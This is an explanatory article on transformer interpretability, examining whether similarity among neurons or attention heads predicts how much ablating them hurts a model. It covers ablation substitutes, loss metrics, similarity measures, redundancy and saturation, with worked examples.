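# Does agreement among neurons or attention heads predict how much a transformer needs them?

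## Neurons, attention heads and what it means for them to agree

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most of the computation happens in its neurons and attention heads. Even GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 used in much of the research on this subject, has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads.

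To find out which components a model needs, researchers ablate them. They replace a component's output with zero, an average or some other substitute, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Ablating every component is slow, and ablating groups is slower. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding the group that matters would mean trying every combination of neurons, which is computationally infeasible for a real model. Agreement might be a faster predictor. It can mean that neurons fire on the same tokens or write in similar directions, that heads attend to the same positions, or that the same component appears again in a separately trained model. Researchers can compute all of this without removing anything, but how well it predicts the damage from a removal is still an open question.

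### The parts of a transformer

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector that stands for the token), and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, removing a component takes one vector out of it. Later layers then read a slightly different stream, so their outputs may change too.

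Neurons sit in the MLP layers (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron), one of which follows each attention layer. A neuron $j$ has a vector of input weights $w_{in}^j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output direction $w_{out}^j$. From a normalised copy $x$ of the residual stream it computes one number, its activation,

$$a_j = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{in}^j \cdot x + b_j),$$

and it adds $a_j\,w_{out}^j$ to the stream. The input weights determine which tokens set the neuron off, and the output direction determines what happens when they do. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95) and squashes large negative ones to nearly nothing (−2 becomes −0.05). In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.17 at its lowest.

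A neuron works on one token position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions, and Elhage and colleagues break its work into three steps. The head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position $j$. At position $i$ it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern, a table with one row per token in which each row sums to one. To get these weights, the head uses two further matrices to score how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

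Two heads can have the same attention pattern $A$ and write quite different things, because $A$ determines only how much a head attends to each position, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes from those positions.

### Measuring the damage

Log loss at a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log loss. If a model gives 0.5 to one correct token and 0.125 to another, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08, their mean is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as guessing evenly among four tokens. An ablation that adds $\Delta$ to the mean log loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$, so a 10% rise in perplexity means an average of about 0.095 of extra loss per token, whatever the starting perplexity.

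Both numbers depend only on the correct token. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before an ablation, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

An ablation can change a model's predictions a good deal without making them worse. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 before an ablation and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 after it, and the first token is correct. The log loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

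### Measuring agreement

Several measures depend on whether a neuron fires, and the definition of firing can greatly change the measured firing rate. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) counts a neuron as firing when its GELU output is above 0.1. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) uses the absolute value of the output, so part of GELU's negative dip also counts as firing. For the same neuron in GPT-2 Small, the reported firing rate is 11.3% with the plain cutoff and 70.9% with the absolute value.

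Given a cutoff, the Jaccard overlap of two neurons is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|F_i \cap F_j|}{|F_i \cup F_j|},$$

where $F_i$ is the set of tokens that make neuron $i$ fire. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value is easy to misread. Take two neurons that have nothing to do with each other and that each fire on 95% of tokens. Both fire on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the tokens, and at least one fires on 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore about 0.90, by chance alone. Two equally unrelated neurons that each fire on 5% of tokens would score 0.03. A raw overlap says very little until one compares it with the chance value for neurons that fire that often, which for rates $p$ and $q$ is $pq/(p+q-pq)$.

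Pearson correlation avoids this particular trap. It uses the size of the activations and subtracts each neuron's mean $\mu$ before comparing:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i-\mu_i)(a_j-\mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j},$$

with $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Independent neurons have a correlation of zero however often they fire. The difference shows up clearly in a group of five neurons for which Balogh reports pairwise Jaccard overlaps from 0.91 up to 0.998. If both members of a pair fire on 95% of tokens, an overlap of 0.91 amounts to a correlation of only about 0.06 between their firing, and an overlap of 0.998 to one of about 0.98. The bottom of that range is hardly distinguishable from chance, while the top is close to identity.

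When researchers search thousands of candidates for a neuron's best match, the best one can correlate well with it even if none is a true counterpart. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) matched neurons across separately trained models this way in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They corrected for the problem by subtracting the best correlation that remained after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called the result excess correlation.

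One can also ignore the activations and compare weights. The cosine similarity of two output directions,

$$\cos(w_{out}^i, w_{out}^j) = \frac{w_{out}^i \cdot w_{out}^j}{\|w_{out}^i\|\,\|w_{out}^j\|},$$

is 1 when the neurons write in the same direction, 0 when the directions are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Random directions in 768 dimensions usually land within 0.07 of zero, so even a modest value can mean something here. A strongly negative one certainly does: Gurnee and colleagues found a pair at −0.886 in GPT-2 Medium, and in their experiments one of the two made the model's predictions more spread out while the other made them less so.

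Different measures of agreement can give different results. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that looked like duplicates based on what activates them, including 105 that respond to the beginning-of-text marker, but very few were literal copies when they compared weights.

Attention heads are usually compared by their attention patterns. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) flatten each head's pattern on a prompt into one long vector, take the cosine similarity between two heads and average it over 100 prompts. They then average a head's similarity over the heads in the same layer and call the result its commonness. They also match heads across training runs to calculate a score they call stability. Chance similarity is a problem for this measure too. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below zero. The first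 token can attend only to itself, so every pair of heads shares at least that row. On a two-token prompt, two heads differ most when one puts all of the second token's attention on the first token and the other puts all of it on the second, but their cosine similarity is still 0.5. The shared row has less effect on longer prompts.

Idle heads can also produce high agreement scores. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token of a text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is how a head switches off, because for the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the vector it would write from that position is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Two heads that are off most of the time will have very similar attention patterns, even if they do different things when they are on.

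Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole populations of neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, still lists it among the most widely used measures. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same examples, one row per example and one column per neuron, with each column's mean subtracted. Linear CKA is

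$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, one makes a table for each layer of how alike it renders every pair of examples, then takes the cosine between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and with a single neuron on each side it reduces to the squared Pearson correlation.

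Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged, so CKA cannot show whether individual neurons match. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and another has $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The CKA between the layers is 1, yet every correlation between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is only about 0.71 in magnitude. Bali and colleagues use CKA to compare what the residual stream holds as a whole, which is a suitable use for it.

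The last measure describes a token. Choose a set of neurons and count how many of them fire:

$$c(t) = \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[a_i(t) > \theta],$$

with $S$ the chosen set and $\theta$ the cutoff. This is the consensus level, and Balogh uses it with seven neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, so that a token scores anywhere from 0 of 7 to 7 of 7. High levels can arise by chance as well. Seven independent neurons that each fire on 75% of tokens would all fire together on about 13% of them.

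### Two questions that are easy to run together

"Does agreement predict importance?" can mean two different things, depending on whether one is comparing components or comparing tokens.

The component question is whether, across neurons or heads, a component's similarity to the others predicts the damage done by removing it alone. The token question is whether, across tokens, the consensus level predicts the damage done by removing the entire MLP layer at that position. Experiments on the token question don't remove the agreeing neurons on their own, but use their firing as an indicator of how much the model needs the whole layer at that token.

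The answer to the token question can be yes while the answer to the component question is no. Imagine a layer of four neurons whose useful contributions add up. Neurons A and B fire on every easy token and write nothing. Neurons C and D fire on every hard token and each add one unit of useful signal. With A and B as the gauge, the consensus level is 2 on easy tokens, where removing the layer loses no useful signal, and 0 on hard tokens, where removing it loses two units. The consensus level therefore perfectly predicts how much the model needs the layer on each token. But similarity can't predict how much the model needs each neuron in this layer, because each has exactly one perfect twin and all four therefore have the same similarity score, while removing A loses nothing and removing C loses one unit on every hard token.

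Similarity can also predict the effect of removing a single neuron without predicting the effect of removing the whole layer. Suppose P and Q fire together on half of the tokens, adding half a unit each, and R fires alone on the other half, adding a whole unit. Removing R, which has no twin, takes away twice as much as removing P or Q. But removing the layer takes away one unit on every token, whether two neurons fire or one.

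Real layers are messier than these toy examples, but at least one real case resembles the first. Balogh found a neuron whose firing marks the tokens where GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer matters most, and removing that neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

### Two opposite expectations

People have drawn opposite conclusions from agreement between neurons, with decent reasons on both sides.

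One idea is that every model trained on a task should learn the concepts that matter for it, so the neurons that recur across models ought to be the important ones. Sajjad and colleagues describe a line of work on machine translation that starts from this idea. Ablating the neurons that ranked highest for similarity across models hurt performance far more than ablating random ones, though these models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Gurnee and colleagues add an indirect argument. The models they studied were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, yet neurons that recur across models tend to have large weights, so they are presumably useful. But when the same researchers inspected the neurons with the largest weights, most were relatively uninteresting and responded mainly to the start of the text.

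Agreement could instead mean duplication. If two neurons carry the same signal, a model can lose one and still have the other. Researchers call a component redundant when other components can supply what it supplied. Sajjad and colleagues also describe work that clusters neurons by correlation and treats the members of a tight cluster as redundant. By that measure, 85% of the neurons in the pretrained models examined were redundant.

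These expectations conflict less than they seem to, since the argument from investment mostly concerns similarity across models and the argument from duplication concerns similarity within one. But a neuron can have both kinds of similarity. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons which recur across models often have near duplicates inside the same model, more than they expected. The explanations they consider predict different effects of ablation. If the extra copies are left over from earlier in training, removing them should not hurt performance. If the copies make independent errors that average out, each removal should hurt performance a little. If they respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones, the harm should fall on rare tokens and may barely show in an average over a whole text. Gurnee and colleagues take the scarcity of exact copies as evidence for the last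 two explanations.

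## How ablation works and how to read its cost

The explanations for near-duplicate neurons predict different drops in performance after ablation, so choosing between the explanations requires measuring those drops properly. One can't simply remove a neuron from a running model, because later layers still read the residual stream, and skipping the neuron amounts to setting its activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Every ablation replaces the original activation with another value, and part of the drop in performance can come from the replacement.

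### What goes in the component's place

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output $A(x)$ on an input $x$ with another value $a$ and runs the rest of the model as usual. The resulting prediction is $M_A(x, a)$. Ablation methods differ in how they choose $a$.

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$, assuming that zero is a neutral value. This is often roughly right for an MLP neuron, since GELU outputs nearly zero when the neuron is off. It is more doubtful for an attention head, because the head's attention weights sum to one. The head therefore always writes some average of value vectors, and later layers may never have received an exact zero from it in training.

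Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a collection of texts, so the result depends on which texts are used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes only the information that varies across the collection and keeps whatever is constant. For example, if every text is a sentence that ends in a person's name, and a head raises the probability of names on all of them, mean ablation leaves that increase in place. This helps a researcher who wants to isolate one narrow skill, but it hides part of what the head does.

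Resampling replaces the component's output with its output from a run on a different text, so the substitute is a value the component really produces, though for the wrong text. Researchers can also choose the other text by hand, which they call counterfactual ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" replaces the one in a run on "The Colosseum is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and grammar the same. This method requires a suitable partner for every text, which is easy to write for a template but may not exist for ordinary prose.

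Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, which sets an activation to its most common value. They find this value by sorting the activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. They assume that an activation has a resting value, usually near zero, and departs from it only when the input contains something relevant.

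Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $L$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's, for instance by KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$, so it is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the model.

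For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on 90% of tokens and 4 on the rest. Suppose also that the damage at each token is proportional either to the distance between the true activation and the substitute or to the square of that distance.

| Method | Substitute | Mean cost, squared distance | Mean cost, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
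| Resampling | 0 or 4, drawn at random | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| Peak | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Optimal | 0.4 (squared) or 0 (plain) | 1.44 | 0.40 |

Mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation in one column and more in the other. Real networks follow neither rule exactly, and nobody knows in advance what form the damage will take. That is a decent reason to search.

### Lost information and unnatural substitutes

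Li and Janson split the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component's output carried about the particular text. Spoofing is harm done by the substitute output, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly divide the damage into lost information and added noise. Deletion is the part to measure when testing how much a model needs a component.

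Some spoofing is nearly unavoidable. All the components compute their outputs from the same text, so those outputs are consistent with one another, and a substitute almost always breaks that consistency. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* also notes that even an ordinary value for one component can form a combination with the others that would almost never arise naturally.

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as small as it can. Li and Janson require that the substitute carry no information about the text, so it has to be a constant or a random draw that doesn't depend on the text. Let $g(a)$ be the mean cost of the constant $a$, the quantity that the search above minimises. A method that draws its substitute at random costs the average of $g(a)$ over the draws, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term:

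$$g(a^*) = \min_a g(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_a[g(a)].$$

Zero, mean and peak ablation and ordinary resampling all meet the requirement, so none of them can have a lower cost than optimal ablation. Like optimal ablation, they delete all the information about the text that the component conveyed, so any cost beyond $g(a^*)$ must be spoofing. In the squared-distance column, resampling's cost of 2.88 consists of 1.44 that any constant would incur and 1.44 of spoofing. Li and Janson concede that $g(a^*)$ may also contain some spoofing, because there may be no value that later layers treat as completely uninformative.

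The gap is large in practice. Li and Janson tested the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must supply the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median head or layer, the cost of optimal ablation was 33.0% of the mean-ablation cost, 17.7% of the resampling cost and 11.1% of the zero-ablation cost. By this measure, about eight ninths of a typical zero-ablation cost came from the zero value itself.

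That may be a little unfair to zero ablation. Every prompt in this task calls for a name, and a fixed vector can encode that. A trained constant can therefore keep supplying what the component supplied on every prompt, while a zero removes it. Li and Janson's definition counts this difference as spoofing, since it isn't information about any particular text, but someone asking what the model needs could reasonably count it as a loss.

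Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own trained constant for each task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lists it among the techniques that become too slow to run as models grow. Simpler substitutes remain common. Balogh, for example, uses zeros to remove GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer.

### How much the choice of substitute matters

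Older comparisons disagree on which simple substitute does the least damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that zeros did significantly less damage than means in image classifiers. Pochinkov and colleagues found that means did slightly less damage than zeros in the language models OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. They ablated growing numbers of randomly chosen individual entries of the averaged value vector $r_i$ inside the attention heads. With half of the entries ablated, the mean log losses were as follows.

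| Substitute | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Resampling (three versions) | 4.26 to 4.89 | 4.52 to 5.88 |

The resampled values came from runs on random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which probably accounts for some of the damage. Peak, mean and zero ablation give similar results because most of these entries centre on zero, so the three replacement values are nearly the same. The ranking of the three also varies. With 90% of the entries ablated, zero ablation did slightly better than mean ablation in Mistral (6.75 against 6.87), though the difference is within the noise.

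Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader check on circuits, sets of units that researchers take to be responsible for a particular task. They tested five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. They found the circuits with two attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate each unit's importance without removing anything. On each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of units selected on at least half of the examples. They then measured accuracy on every task after ablating each circuit, once with zero ablation and once with mean ablation.

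For circuits made of neurons, the accuracy drops under the two substitutes had a correlation of 0.86 using one attribution method and 0.80 using the other. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that recurred in 75% or 85% of examples, the correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, they were 0.90 to 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result from a smaller comparison. Ablating the five heads most important for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

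These results concern sets of units already thought to be important. Testing whether similarity predicts the effect of ablation requires ranking components one by one, and the choice of substitute activation seems to matter more for those rankings. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 Small's heads and MLP layers under counterfactual ablation and compared that ranking with those from other methods. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation, but only 0.590 for zero ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a related problem, that gradient-based attribution methods that predicted the effects of swapping in activations from other prompts were much worse at predicting the effects of setting activations to zero.

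Part of the explanation may be how far a model's mean activations are from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1% of residual stream entries that responded most strongly to a grammatical distinction in each of seven models. In five of the models, where mean activations were very close to zero, the accuracy drops from replacing entries with zeros and from replacing them with their means correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2 XL, where means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Residual stream entries aren't neurons, but this weakest match is a concern because much of the work on agreement relies on the GPT-2 family.

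### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a task if the model does worse without it. It is sufficient if the model can still do the task when a researcher keeps that component and ablates the alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Breaking either one breaks the task, but if both are broken, repairing only one doesn't restore it. If C instead needs only one of the two, repairing either is enough, and breaking only one does no harm. Redundant components are like A and B in this second case, so they can pass a test of sufficiency while failing a test of necessity.

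*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that one set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preserved 69.9% of the full model's accuracy on average when all the other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that set reduced accuracy by only about 5.6%. The suggested explanations are redundancy and the removal of other heads that had been interfering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats necessity as a claim that the output for a specific input would have been different without the component. A shift in the average over many inputs doesn't establish that for any one of them.

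Removing any large enough part of a model tends to hurt it, so a raw drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Li and Subramani compare each circuit $S$ with a random set $R$ from outside it, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP layers:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R \;-\; \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 80% intact, 60% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (60 − 30)/80, or 0.375. The raw drop would give (80 − 30)/80, or 0.625. Under zero ablation, neuron circuits had an average necessity of 0.49 with one attribution method and 0.50 with the other. Some individual models changed in ways that the overall correlations don't show. Switching from zeros to means lowered the necessity of one method's neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49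 to 0.36 in the other.

Comparing ablation with a random control can change the conclusion. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiment, replacing the top 1% of entries with zeros lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 7.88. But replacing random entries lowered accuracy by 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 with means, so the damage beyond chance was 5.93 points with zeros and only 2.06 with means. Zeroing the top 5% of entries doubled the raw drop to 15.17 points, but zeroing a random 5% lowered accuracy by 12.72, leaving a difference of only 2.45 points.

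Matching isn't always possible. In the smallest Gemma model, the circuits from one of Li and Subramani's attribution methods contain roughly 20 or more of the 26 MLP layers, which leaves too few other layers for an exact control. Tests of agreement are also harder to control because neurons that fire on most tokens overlap heavily by chance, and removing them may do more damage just because they write to the residual stream more often. A fair control for similarity would have to match neurons on number, layer, firing rate and the size of what they write.

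A component may be necessary for a task without being specific to it, since the model might need it for everything. To test for specificity, Li and Subramani take the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit and subtract the average loss when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the difference was 0.7 points with one attribution method and 5.4 with the other. For neuron circuits, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern among neurons in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating another domain's neurons, whether their activations were replaced with zeros, means or counterfactual values.

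Li and Subramani also measured consistency, the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6% or 78.4% for heads and MLP layers, depending on the attribution method, and about 4% for neurons. Consistency is a kind of agreement across examples, and the units with the most of it were largely the ones that every task needed. In one of the Llama models, all six circuits shared 17 units, 14 of them MLP layers.

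### How the metric changes the verdict

Log loss calculated with natural logarithms comes in units called nats. If an ablation raises perplexity by a fraction $r$, it adds

$$\Delta = \ln(1 + r)$$

nats to the mean loss. When Balogh removed GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer, perplexity rose by 43.3% on tokens at the lowest consensus level and by 10.1% at the highest. In nats, the rises are 0.360 and 0.096. The larger cost is 4.3 times the smaller one in percentages and 3.7 times in nats. For small rises the two scales hardly differ (1% is 0.00995 nats), but they come apart quickly, and a 900% rise is only 2.3 nats. Nats are also easier to add. Two successive removals that each raise perplexity by 43.3% raise it by 105% in total, while their costs in nats simply sum to 0.72.

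Switching between perplexity and log loss never reverses the sign of a cost. Switching to probability can. Take two tokens, an easy one and a hard one, and suppose that removing a layer changes the probabilities of the correct tokens like this:

| | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, easy token | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probability, hard token | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Mean probability | 0.427 | 0.451 |
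| Log loss, easy token | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Log loss, hard token | 5.81 | 6.91 |
| Mean log loss | 2.99 | 3.51 |

Removing the layer improves the model's mean probability on the correct tokens but raises its log loss by 0.52 nats, a 68% rise in perplexity. Mean probability improves because the easy token gains 0.05, far more than the 0.002 the hard token loses. Log loss gets worse because that small drop cuts the hard token's probability to a third, which raises its loss by 1.10 nats, while the easy token's loss falls by only 0.06. Accuracy would almost certainly not change, since the model's top guess is right on the easy token and wrong on the hard one with or without the layer.

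These results are all valid. Log loss is the best-justified measure of what the model needs, because training reduced it directly. But it gives a lot of weight to tokens that the model predicts badly with or without a given layer, so the layer can look valuable for making very bad predictions slightly less bad.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar disagreement with real heads. Two heads in GPT-2 Small are known to lower the right name's score in indirect object identification. Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt, restored one head at a time to its original output, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When the altered prompt had one name swapped for the other, they detected only one of the two heads using the probability of the right name, but both using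 the logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores before the softmax. A plausible reason is that probability can't fall below zero. When the right name's probability is already near zero, a harmful head can't lower it much further, but it can still widen the gap between the scores.

### Reading a cost near zero

If zeroing a neuron hardly changes the model's predictions, the model can evidently do without that neuron's output on those texts, as long as everything else stays in place. The choice of substitute value is less of a concern here than when the damage is large. Optimal ablation never does more damage than zero ablation, so if zeroing does almost none, the information lost must be small too. Large damage from zeroing doesn't show that much information was lost, because it might be mostly due to spoofing.

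This reasoning works if the measure is something like KL divergence, which can't go below zero. With log loss, improvements on some tokens can cancel damage on others.

A small average increase in loss can also include a large local effect. A 0.1% rise in perplexity adds about 0.001 nats per token to the average loss, which could mean 0.001 nats on every token or a full nat on one token in a thousand. Removing one of two near-duplicate neurons could concentrate the damage in this way if they differ only on rare features.

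A neuron may do something in the intact model even if ablating it barely lowers performance, and the model may still need the neuron's near-duplicates. The neuron may be redundant, or later components may respond to the ablation in a way that restores part of the effect. Sometimes the model already performs near chance, so it has almost no performance to lose. In Li and Subramani's tests, Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on true-or-false logic problems, where guessing gives about 50%, and ablating the circuit for that task lowered the score hardly more than the control did.

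Ablation can also have almost no effect because it removed the wrong components. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B using features, which are patterns in the residual stream that a separately trained network identifies. On indirect object identification, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani instead ablated each example's own highest-scoring features, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. Some of that fall may be general damage, because these sets were larger, with a thousand features or more per example. Li and Subramani conclude that the features shared across examples encode the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

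## Why similar components can have different ablation costs

An ablation removes one component and leaves the others running, so its cost depends partly on what the others still supply. Write $C$ for ablation cost. The interaction between two components $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j) = C(\{i,j\}) - C(i) - C(j).$$

If the interaction is zero, the cost of removing both components equals the sum of their individual costs. A positive interaction means that removing both does more damage than that sum, as expected when the components are redundant, and a negative interaction means that it does less. The definition doesn't include similarity, so whether similarity affects the costs depends on how the components' outputs affect the loss.

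### Identical neurons and saturated predictions

Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and let the margin $m$ be the right token's score minus the wrong token's score. The softmax gives the right token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose for now that each neuron adds a fixed amount to the margin and that removing a neuron changes nothing else.

Suppose two identical neurons each add 3 to the correct token's logit margin over the only alternative, and the rest of the model adds nothing. The margin is 6 and the loss is 0.002 nats. Removing one neuron lowers the margin to 3 and raises the loss to 0.049, so each neuron has an ablation cost of 0.046 nats. Removing both lowers the margin to 0, which makes the two tokens equally likely, and the joint cost is 0.691 nats. Each neuron looks nearly useless when removed individually, though the pair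 accounts for the entire prediction.

| Neurons | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that add 3 each | 0.046 | 0.691 | 0.598 |
| One that adds 3 | 0.645 | | |
| Two that add 0.5 each | 0.161 | 0.380 | 0.058 |
| One that adds 0.5 | 0.219 | | |

Having a twin cuts the loss increase from ablating a single neuron by 93% for the strong neuron but by only 27% for the weak one. The reductions differ because the loss flattens as the margin grows. Near a margin $m$, each extra unit of margin lowers the loss by $1-p$ nats, where $p$ is the probability of the right token. That is 0.5 nats at a margin of zero but 0.0025 at a margin of 6, where the prediction is saturated.

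A similar neuron gives no such protection on tokens that the model gets badly wrong. If the rest of the model puts the right token 10 logits behind, two neurons that add 3 each bring the margin to −4. Removing one raises the loss by 2.98 nats and removing both raises it by 5.98, so the increases nearly add.

The calculation uses only the amount that each neuron adds. One neuron could raise the right token's score by 3 and another could lower the wrong token's score by 3, with quite different output directions, and their costs would match those of the identical pair. So similarity lowers the single ablation cost only where the prediction is saturated, and even there a dissimilar neuron can do the same job. (With a full vocabulary the loss formula still holds if $m$ is the log odds of the right token, but the neurons' contributions to $m$ then add only approximately.)

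Saturation also matters for the token question. If a layer adds exactly 1 to the margin on every token, removing it raises the loss by 0.004 nats where the margin was 6 and by 0.5 nats where it was 0.5. Activity in any set of neurons that fire mostly on easy tokens would then predict a smaller increase, even though the layer contributes the same amount to the margin on every token. This effect alone could produce a correlation between consensus level and the layer's ablation cost, unless the comparison accounts for how predictable each token was.

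### Firing together, writing different things

Two neurons that always fire together can have opposite effects. Suppose the rest of the model gives a margin of 1, neuron A adds 3 and neuron B subtracts 3. Removing A raises the loss by 1.81 nats, and removing B lowers it by 0.30. Removing both changes nothing, so the interaction is −1.52. Any measure based only on firing would score the two neurons as identical, but the cosine similarity of their output directions could be as low as −1.

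Whole layers can also partly oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew later. It was also absent from GPT-2 and Phi, so GPT-2 may be an unrepresentative model for studying opposing outputs.

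A neuron with a small output can also matter more than one with a large output. Suppose the other components leave the right token 0.2 behind its rival, and one neuron adds 0.5 to the right token's margin. Removing that neuron raises the loss by 0.244 nats and makes the answer wrong. That increase is about five times what removing one neuron from the strong pair above causes, even though that neuron adds six times as much to the margin. But a neuron that is unlike the others isn't necessarily important on every input. If the margin were 6, removing the same 0.5 would raise the loss by less than 0.002 nats.

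### Self-repair

All of this assumed that the remaining components behave as they did before the ablation. They often don't, because later components respond to the residual stream, which the ablation has changed. For example, Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's partial reversal of the previous layer's output grows and shrinks with the strength of that output.

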